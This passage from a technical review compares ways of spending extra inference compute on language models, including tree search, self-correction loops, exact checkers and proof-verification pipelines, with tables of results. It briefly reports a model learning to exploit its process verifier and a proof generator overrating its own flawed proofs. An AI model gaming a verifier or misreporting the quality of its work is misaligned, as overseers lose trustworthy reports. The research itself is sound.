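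The generator's own probabilities look more useful in theory. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a fundamental advantage for beam search over best-of-n. In its analysis, the search estimates token probabilities from sampled continuations and uses them to discard branches. The reward model scores only complete answers, so it doesn't have to judge early steps. This method can help only if the generator tends to assign higher probability to right continuations than to wrong ones, and the losses for Llama and Mistral suggest that it often doesn't.

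Asking the generator for an explicit score has also worked poorly in planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 40 solvable tasks, such as stacking blocks, routing parcels and assigning hospital beds. A program checked every finished plan exactly but gave no help during the search. Their version of Tree of Thoughts proposed three continuations of each partial plan, scored them from 0 to 10 and kept the best two. After six rounds, the model completed the best partial plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

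| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 35.0 |

Tree of Thoughts did worse than a direct answer for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With 40 tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 points to be significant. The experiment didn't include re-ranking, but one tree search used as many tokens as about seven plans with step-by-step reasoning.

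Most failures were of a kind the scores should have caught. Across all the prompting methods, 89 per cent of the failed plans included an action that was impossible at that point, such as lifting a block with another on top. A checker can detect such an action as soon as it appears, but the model's own scores, given at every round of the search, didn't prevent these errors.

### Do reasoning models change the result?

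Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not use reasoning models as generators in the planning test because such models already do part of what these methods add from outside. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and can try an approach, detect an error and go back within a single answer.

DeepSeek considered both process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and Monte Carlo tree search when it developed its reasoning model R1, but gave up on both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three problems with process reward models: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model trained against such a verifier learns to exploit it. Tree search was difficult because the number of possible continuations grows much faster in text than in chess. Limiting the options at each point could trap the search in a poor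 region, and DeepSeek struggled to train a value model good enough to guide it. DeepSeek instead rewarded the model for its final results, such as maths answers that matched a reference.

These failures concern training. The same report says that process reward models re-rank answers well and can assist guided search, and that MCTS can improve results at inference when it has a pre-trained value model. DeepSeek objected that the benefits in training didn't justify the extra computation.

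On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, R1 left little for any selection method to gain. It solved 79.8 per cent on average with one attempt and 86.7 per cent by majority vote. Its coverage, the share of problems that at least one of 64 attempts solved, was 90.0 per cent, so a perfect verifier choosing among those attempts would have gained one problem over the vote. Search could do better only by solving problems that all 64 attempts got wrong. For GPT-4o, a vote among 64 answers raised the score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, so training the model to reason achieved far more than repeated sampling.

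In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran beam search on reasoning models, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two, while for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B it stayed flat or declined. The search kept the candidates to which the generator assigned the highest probability, so the result extends the losses of Llama and Mistral to stronger models but doesn't show how a reasoning model would perform with a good step verifier.

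Agarwal and colleagues also found that answer length, which takes no extra computation to measure, can predict correctness. On easier problems, R1's shorter answers were right 95 per cent of the time and its longer ones 72 per cent. On harder problems, however, Qwen3-32B was right 22 per cent of the time with short answers and 45 per cent with long ones. Where length does predict correctness, it helps methods that compare finished answers, because the final length of a partial answer is unknown.

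## Can a model correct its answers on its own judgement?

Unreliable scores for unfinished answers limit tree search. Iterative correction avoids this problem because it reviews only finished answers. In the simplest form, called intrinsic self-correction, the model decides whether to change its own answer without a test suite, a tool or a second model. Accuracy rises only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

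### When does another round help?

Suppose that the model reviews every answer in every round, and that four probabilities describe the review:

- d, the chance that it flags a wrong answer
- f, the chance that it repairs a wrong answer it has flagged
- a, the chance that it flags a right answer by mistake
- b, the chance that it spoils a right answer it has flagged

A wrong answer then turns right with probability df, and a right answer turns wrong with probability ab. If A is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

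A(1 − ab) + (1 − A)df.

Gains and losses cancel out when accuracy reaches

df / (df + ab).

Further rounds move accuracy towards this limit from either side. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the limits are:

| d | a | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

Correction lowers accuracy whenever the model starts above the limit. At d = 0.8 and a = 0.2, a model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 63.6 per cent after one round, while one that starts at 90 per cent drops to 83.4 per cent.

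A stronger generator therefore needs better judgement. If the model judges right and wrong answers equally well, its verdicts must be more accurate than this before a round of correction gains anything, again with f = 0.3 and b = 0.5:

| Starting accuracy | Verdict accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 53% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 97% |

These figures are for improving on the first answer. Re-ranking improves on it too, so beating re-ranking will usually take a better verifier still.

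Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the share of right answers that stayed right (1 − ab) and the share of wrong answers that became right (df) in a single round, and used these to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. They also gave Llama-3-8B sets of prepared first answers that ranged from all wrong to all right, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. They call the limit an upper bound, but if a model starts above it, accuracy falls towards it, which makes it a lower bound in that case.

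With an oracle, a = 0 and the formula gives a long-run accuracy of 100 per cent. This holds only if the model has some chance of repairing every wrong answer, because more rounds don't help on problems it can never solve.

The formula also assumes that the model reviews every answer again in each round, but many real loops stop at the first answer the model accepts. If each verdict were independent of the last, stopping there would improve accuracy, because a later false alarm could not overturn a right answer that had been accepted. At d = 0.8 and a = 0.2, a loop that starts at 60 per cent accuracy and runs until the model accepts an answer would end at 77 per cent instead of 71.

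### Gains with an answer key, losses without one

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments. They prompted a model for an answer, then for a review of it, then for a new answer based on the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop consulted the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

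| Model and benchmark | First answer | With answer key | On its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when self-correction used the answer key and fell when it didn't. GPT-4's loss on GSM8K fits the two-state model's prediction for a strong generator. GPT-4 began with 191 of 200 answers right, so it had only nine wrong answers to fix and 191 right ones it could change to wrong. It ended with 178 right.

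Part of the gain with the answer key requires no reasoning. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and GPT-3.5's score on it rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent with the key. Two random guesses at each missed question, without repeating an option already tried, would have raised it to 87.9 per cent.

The losses depended on the model and the prompt. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which encourages a change even if nothing is wrong. They also tried three prompts that were more neutral. After two rounds, Llama-2 fell from 62.0 per cent on GSM8K to between 30.5 and 41.5. GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, at most six questions out of 200, which suggests that self-correction did not help but is not clear evidence of harm.

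Correction also did worse than voting when both used the same number of answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to GSM8K problems, and this debate scored 83.2 per cent after six answers and 83.0 after nine. A majority vote, which needs no verifier, scored 85.3 per cent with six answers and 88.2 with nine.

Some earlier gains from self-correction came from an incomplete first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback stage made clear that it had to include all of them. Huang and colleagues put this requirement into the first prompt. The first attempt then covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts, compared with the 67.0 per cent that Self-Refine had reported after correction. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

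### Finding an error is harder than repairing it

Intrinsic correction could fail because models overlook their errors or because they cannot fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2, 2,186 in all, to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did so for the fifth. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the exact step or correctly reported no mistake in only 52.9 per cent of cases.

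In a test of repair, PaLM 2 was told where the first mistake was. The system deleted everything from that step on, sampled a different step and let the model finish. This repaired 18 to 44 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the task, and spoiled up to 11 per cent of right ones. Some right answers were at risk because they rested on faulty reasoning, which the system also deleted. Restarting from a random step repaired 5 to 22 per cent of wrong answers, so some repairs came simply from having another try.

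On the object-tracking task, the system corrected 43.9 per cent of wrong answers and made 6.7 per cent of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a starting accuracy of 50 per cent to 68.6 per cent, but lower one of 99 per cent to 92.8 per cent. In the two-state model, correction lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above 87 per cent, even though the system was given the location of every mistake.

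They then simulated less accurate error-finders, which gave the true location some of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers repaired overtook the share of right answers spoiled when the error-finder was about 60 to 70 per cent accurate. This is well below the 90 per cent of Chen and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable. An error-finder has to pick the right step out of five to 25, so guessing scores far below the 50 per cent it would score on pairs of answers, and the baseline here is the model's first answer instead of re-ranking. Repairing a larger share than is spoiled (df > ab) also guarantees a gain only if at most half the model's first answers are right. If 90 per cent were right, the share repaired would have to be more than nine times the share spoiled for accuracy to improve.

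Tyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to find mistakes. It did better than prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy of 6 to 38 per cent was still too low. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that newer models still struggled to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, even when given a reference solution.

### Right answers that stay in the loop

A more recent paper, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), makes errors easier to find by having the model write its reasoning as separate steps, each with a single calculation or deduction. The model then judges its answer. If it rejects the answer, it names the first faulty step, and the system restarts from just before that step. The tests covered eight open models and 540 problems in maths, science and common sense.

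When an oracle made the first judgement, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points and usually exceeded that of a majority vote among ten answers. The vote had no access to the oracle, however, so re-ranking ten answers with the same oracle would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment does show that a restart from before the first real mistake was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that left the mistake in place.

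Without the oracle, the models accepted 89 per cent of their right answers at the first review, but the share kept falling in later rounds and was only 75 per cent over all rounds together. Selection probably explains much of this fall. Right answers leave the loop once the model accepts them, so many of those that remain are answers it has already doubted at least once. One false alarm therefore makes another more likely, and stopping at the first accepted answer helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent.

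Even so, the loop corrected 10.8 per cent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 per cent of the initially right ones wrong. At these rates, it raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 73 per cent of the first answers are right.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table covers a version of the method in which the model also writes questions about its solution and answers them without looking at the solution. Verdict accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and equals discrimination accuracy if ties are split evenly. The last three columns give the percentage of all 540 problems solved. The votes come from a separate run, in which the accuracy of the first answers differed by up to four points.

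| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Verdict accuracy | First answer | After correction | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54 | 76 | 65.0 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama 8B | 76 | 68 | 72.0 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 70B | 43 | 93 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 35 | 90 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 52 | 90 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
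| Qwen 32B | 46 | 92 | 69.0 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79 | 91 | 85.0 | 58.1 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 96 | 90.5 | 62.6 | 84.8 | 69.8 |

Correction never beat the vote for the six models with a verdict accuracy of 72 per cent or less, but beat it by 10 and 15 points for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, whose verdict accuracies were 85 and 90.5 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence that intrinsic correction can be worthwhile once a model's judgement is good enough, and the turning point is close to the one in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

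Some of the GPT-OSS gains, which included a jump from 28 to 83 per cent on AIME problems, may come from reasoning that the models would normally have done before answering. Samanta and colleagues turned off the models' private reasoning for the solutions so that every step would be visible. GPT-OSS-120B's first answers averaged only about 530 tokens, but reviewing a problem took about 10,200. That is as many tokens as about 20 further answers, so the vote of ten answers used fewer tokens than correction did.

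### A benchmark that reports gains

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared eleven correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and concluded that the methods substantially improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But Reflexion without outside tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH.

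The large gain on GPQA is hard to trust. The models scored 18.6 per cent before correction, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among GPQA's four options. Something other than poor reasoning, perhaps answers in the wrong format, must have lowered the baseline. A second prompt could fix such a fault even if the models couldn't judge whether their answers were correct.

On GSM8K, a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0 per cent, about the same as Self-Refine's 91.7. On MATH, Self-Refine was clearly ahead, with 81.8 per cent against 72.6. These scores come from about 100 questions per dataset, and the main comparison doesn't include voting or re-ranking using the same amount of computation. The results are therefore evidence that a second pass can improve on a first answer, but weaker evidence that it is the best use of the extra computation.

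Tie and colleagues found much smaller gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model. They suggest that the model already corrects itself while answering.

### Can training replace the verifier?

Models can be trained with known answers that aren't available when they are in use. SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve on its own first attempt. DeepSeek's R1, whose training rewarded final results, learned to correct itself without a separate correction stage. In both cases, the model is trained with an accurate check, so it doesn't need one when it answers.

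Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured how well models recover from a mistake in mid-answer. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

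| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500 | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

R1 recovered almost completely. Ordinary models of around 70 billion parameters still solved more than 40 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens an existing ability. The ability can be fragile. QwQ's score on GSM8K fell from 66.4 to 24.0 per cent when a different model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-checking.

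Planted errors are probably easier for a model to detect than its own. A changed number often contradicts the problem statement, whereas the model's own mistake follows from the same reasoning it would use to check the answer. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may make recovery artificially easy.

### Solving, checking and revising proofs

Proofs are a harder test, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system in which one model plays every role:

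1. Write a solution, then review and improve it.
2. Check it step by step and list critical errors and gaps in the justification.
3. Optionally review this list and remove false alarms.
4. Revise the solution and check it again.
5. Accept it only if it passes five checks.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The evaluation group MathArena had tested re-ranking on the same problems by having each model choose the best of its own 32 solutions. Gemini scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 per cent and GPT-5 38.1 per cent.

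Correction clearly beat re-ranking here, but the budgets were not equal. Gemini's first draft almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens, which is too few for a typical problem of this kind. Each review and revision gave it a new allowance, while each of the 32 re-ranked solutions had to fit within a single allowance. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure until it produced an accepted solution. The low re-ranking scores also mean that correction had few right answers to turn wrong, which favours it in the two-state model.

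Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's accuracy, but they report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes objects to steps that a mathematician would consider trivial. Requiring a proof to pass five checks suits such a verifier. If the checks were independent and each missed a flaw 30 per cent of the time, only 0.2 per cent of flawed proofs would pass all five. If each wrongly rejected a sound proof 10 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of sound proofs would still pass, and the rest would go back for a revision that might do no harm. Because the same model performs every check, a flaw that it consistently misses would still get through.

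In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained its verifier instead of relying on prompts. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned a reward for predicting the score. The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so a second model, the meta-verifier, checked whether the reported flaws were real. Adding the meta-verifier to training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the improvement was in the explanations, it can't be compared with a threshold for the accuracy of verdicts.

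Shao and colleagues also found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the generator to assess itself honestly, with 76 per cent of the reward for the proof and 24 per cent for the assessment. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, proofs improved substantially as the number of successive attempts rose from one to eight. In the same experiment, they also re-ranked 32 proofs by the generator's own scores. But the revised proofs took up to eight times as many attempts, and DeepSeek's verifier marked all the results.

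For the hardest problems, the system combined re-ranking with correction. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it kept the 64 best-scored proofs and wrote a separate revision of each in response to each of eight reviews, choosing reviews that reported a flaw first. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A full run could produce about 8,000 revised proofs and, at 64 checks each, half a million reviews. Human experts confirmed that it solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

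A sound proof is likely to pass all 64 checks only if each check very rarely rejects sound proofs. If each check wrongly rejected a sound proof 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 4 per cent of sound proofs would pass them all. If the rate were 1 per cent, about half would pass.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks answers in two directions. It substitutes the final answer back into the problem's conditions, then goes through the reasoning step by step. Both checks must approve the same solution, so any revision cancels earlier approvals. On 170 competition problems and seven model settings, it scored 13.5 points higher on average than the strongest existing method tested. Software handles exact calculations, so the model does not rely only on its own judgement. The comparison with sampling was also weak, because the sampling baseline drew only three solutions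 per problem.

Google's Aletheia applies a similar loop of generator, verifier and reviser to research mathematics. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it has solved four problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. It also solved six of the ten FirstProof problems, whose solutions mathematicians had not yet made public. These results don't show how many wrong proofs its verifier accepted, or whether re-ranking a larger set of proofs would have worked as well.

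Checkers can also raise false alarms on research proofs because mathematicians leave many conventions unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a model-based checker that failed in three runs to validate a sound proof by Aletheia. When the researchers stated an assumption about linearity and supplied a sketch of the reference solution, the checker still raised an objection at first but then correctly withdrew it. To reduce false alarms, OSVerify, a proof-checking agent described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), has one agent flag possible errors and another confirm them, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does in training.

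A missed error can do more damage when several agents work on one proof. In Danus, a system described in *Turing Agent* (2026), agents work in parallel, and a language model reviews each intermediate result before it enters a shared store. A false result that passes this review can become a premise for every other agent.

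## What changes when an exact checker gives the feedback?

The gains Huang and colleagues reported from self-correction depended on an answer key, which users don't have. For some problems, a program can check an answer exactly without a key, for example by confirming that a plan reaches its goal or that a proof follows from its premises. These problems test the other half of Chen and colleagues' finding, that correction and tree search beat re-ranking once the verifier is nearly perfect.

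With an exact checker, a loop that stops at the first accepted answer can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Re-ranking solves a problem whenever one of its candidates is right. Correction therefore does better than re-ranking only if a revision is more likely to be right than a fresh attempt at the same problem.

A revision can be a better choice than a fresh attempt even if its success rate is well below the model's average, because a failed attempt is a sign that the problem is hard. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 80 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 45 per cent. After one failure, a fresh attempt succeeds only 23 per cent of the time, so a revision that works 30 per cent of the time is better.

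### Graph colouring, number puzzles and plans

Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. Solutions can be hard to find, but a short program can check one by looking at every connection. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on 100 such problems, each with 10 to 17 points. Its first answer was right on 16. When it criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds, it ended with a right answer on only one.

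GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs, but as a critic it recognised none of them. In 39 of those runs, it objected to conflicts that did not exist, and the loop continued. In the other run, the correct colouring counted only because the loop ran out of rounds. An exact checker that stopped each run at the first correct colouring would have raised the score from 1 to 40 per cent, even with GPT-4's false criticisms as the only feedback.

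Results were about as good when an exact checker also wrote the feedback, whether that feedback gave only a verdict, named one conflict or listed them all. Sampling 15 independent answers and using the checker to pick a correct one also worked about as well.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to the Game of 24 and to Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of actions and objects disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of correction. The table gives the percentage solved:

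| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors named | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh samples, exact checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh samples, exact checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

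Every method that used the exact checker beat the first answer. A majority vote among 15 answers gained at most two points, so extra answers helped little without a way to recognise the right one.

The researchers also measured GPT-4's own verdicts on a separate set of answers. In the last column below, discrimination accuracy is calculated from the other two, with ties split evenly:

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination accuracy |
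|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3 | 10.4 | 84.4 |
| Graph colouring | 4.2 | 6.5 | 48.8 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9 | 0.5 | 51.2 |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 judged 72.4 per cent of the 500 colourings correctly. Rejecting all of them would have scored 76.4 per cent, because 382 were wrong. Self-criticism helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could tell correct answers from wrong ones fairly well and already solved 40 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. Even there, self-criticism did worse than drawing 15 fresh samples and testing them with the exact checker.

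### How much did detailed criticism add?

In Blocksworld, naming the first faulty action instead of giving a bare verdict raised the score for correction from 60 to 87 per cent. Drawing 15 fresh samples scored 68 per cent and drawing 25 scored 72, so correction beat both only with the more detailed feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of detail made very little difference, but that is true only of the other three tasks, where the gaps are at most four points and could easily be chance.

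In Blocksworld, correction beat re-ranking because of the information in the checker's error messages. These messages probably helped because they described faults the model could fix locally, such as an attempt to pick up a block with another on top. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing one point's colour to remove a conflict can easily create another. The same kind of message did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could barely interpret the disguised actions.

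Correction also takes more compute per attempt than fresh sampling, which reuses one short prompt. Each correction prompt repeats all the earlier answers and criticisms, so the total text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. On every task except Blocksworld, 25 fresh samples beat every form of correction.

### The proposal to pair models with external checkers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models should propose solutions and leave the judgement of correctness to other software. Their design, LLM-Modulo, works like this:

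1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. It translates the plan into whatever format each checker needs.
3. "Hard" critics test correctness, for example whether every action is possible or the trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
4. A controller combines the objections into one new prompt, and may also push the model towards a different kind of plan.
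5. The loop returns a plan once every hard critic accepts it.

Any plan the system returns satisfies its hard critics, but the system may fail to return one because it can only accept plans that the language model proposes. Within 15 rounds, it solved 82 per cent of problems in Blocksworld and 70 per cent in Logistics, another standard planning task, but only about 10 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld.

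On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier prompting methods succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. LLM-Modulo, which gives the model feedback from external critics, reached about six times that rate in ten rounds but still left most trips unsolved. Kambhampati and colleagues compared it with other prompting methods, not with fresh samples filtered by the same critics. The result therefore supports using external checkers, but it doesn't show that the model needed their feedback.

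Ordinary planning software already solves problems like Blocksworld, and Kambhampati and colleagues agree that it can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies. They defend LLM-Modulo on the grounds that such software cannot express some problems and that critics are easier to combine than complete planners.

The design moves some of the risk into the critics. A planning checker relies on a description of what each action requires and changes, and Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models help write these descriptions and experts correct them. In the travel study, language models also wrote some of the critics' code. If a mistake in the descriptions or code goes uncorrected, the checker will give exact answers about the wrong problem.

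### Is it better to repair a program or write a new one?

In programming, tests can provide both a verdict and an error message. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh samples using equal compute. A model wrote several programs and ran them against the tests. If all of them failed, it explained each failure and wrote a repaired version. The same tests decided whether the final program was right, so the verifier was exact by definition.

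The researchers counted every program, original or repaired, towards the budget. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times as high when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once as when it wrote 20 fresh ones. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Counting tokens instead, including those in the explanations, gave the same overall pattern.

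The best relative gains over fresh sampling were 8 per cent for GPT-4 on APPS, 10 per cent for Code Llama on HumanEval, and 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34 per cent on competition-level problems, the hardest in APPS.

Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would beat fresh attempts, because the two often succeed on the same problems. Writing more initial programs helped more reliably than trying more repairs of each. A larger first batch is more likely to include a nearly correct program, while repairs of one bad program all start from the same mistake.

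Better explanations made a larger difference. When a stronger model explained the failures, the weaker model's repairs beat both self-repair and fresh samples at every budget. When human programmers wrote the explanations in a small study, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. The test feedback was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the explanations.

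These comparisons don't show that a stronger model is best used to write explanations for a weaker one. An explanation can give away part of the solution, and the stronger model might have solved the problem more efficiently by writing the program itself.

The modest gains from self-repair may also be due more to the models of 2023 than to the method. The newer Sonnet 4.6 gained much more in *Seq@K*, with only a pass/fail verdict as feedback.

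### Current models and equivalence proofs

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five recent models to prove that two programs behave the same way, using 100 pairs of programs in each of two small languages. The models divided the programs into matching fragments and stated what was true before and after each one. A checker tested whether the steps fitted together, and the solver cvc5 tested individual claims.

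Over all 1,000 attempts, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4 per cent without feedback to 79.7 per cent with it. But the first figure is based on each model's first response, and the second on the best of up to three complete proofs. The feedback condition also included extra calls to fix malformed proofs and fill in missing parts. No condition had the model start again without feedback the same number of times.

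A rough bound shows how much this matters. By the coverage formula, three independent attempts with an average success rate of p solve at most 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks. The last column gives this limit for each model:

| Model | First response | With feedback | Upper bound for three fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94.0 | over 97 | over 99.9 |
| Opus-5.5 | 54.5 | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 89.6 |
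| GPT-6-Luna | 40.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.0 | about 50 | 78.4 |

Only Opus-5.5 exceeded the bound, so three fresh attempts could not have produced its gain. Part of that gain may have been in formatting, since 58 of its 200 first responses were malformed. For the other models, fresh attempts might have done as well as feedback, although their real scores would be lower than the bound.

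Feedback also fixed some kinds of error more often than others. The models recovered from 126 of 170 responses that the software could not read, and from 125 of 159 proofs with an invalid step. They recovered less often when a claim about the programs was false (35 of 61) or the proof reached the wrong conclusion (17 of 46). Unreadable responses accounted for about two-fifths of the 303 recoveries.

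Adding the 303 recoveries to the 564 proofs accepted at first gives 867, but only 797 passed in the end. About 70 tasks with an acceptable first response therefore ended without an accepted proof, probably because the system had models expand unproved parts of a proof before the full check. Wang and colleagues note that this can introduce errors. An exact checker protects correct answers only if the system runs it before changing them. Checking each first response and keeping those that passed would have raised the final score to 86.7 per cent.

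An accepted proof may also depend heavily on the solver, cvc5. Models could leave claims unproved, and the proof still counted if cvc5 confirmed them. In 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted first responses, the model proved nothing itself and left the whole argument to cvc5. The solver's checks are also limited, because it follows loops for only a bounded number of iterations.

These models judged individual claims far better than GPT-4 judged colourings, matching cvc5's verdicts in 98.8 per cent of cases. But most of the claims were true, and the models accepted 27 of the 411 that cvc5 refuted.

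### Did tree search beat a plain loop in Lean?

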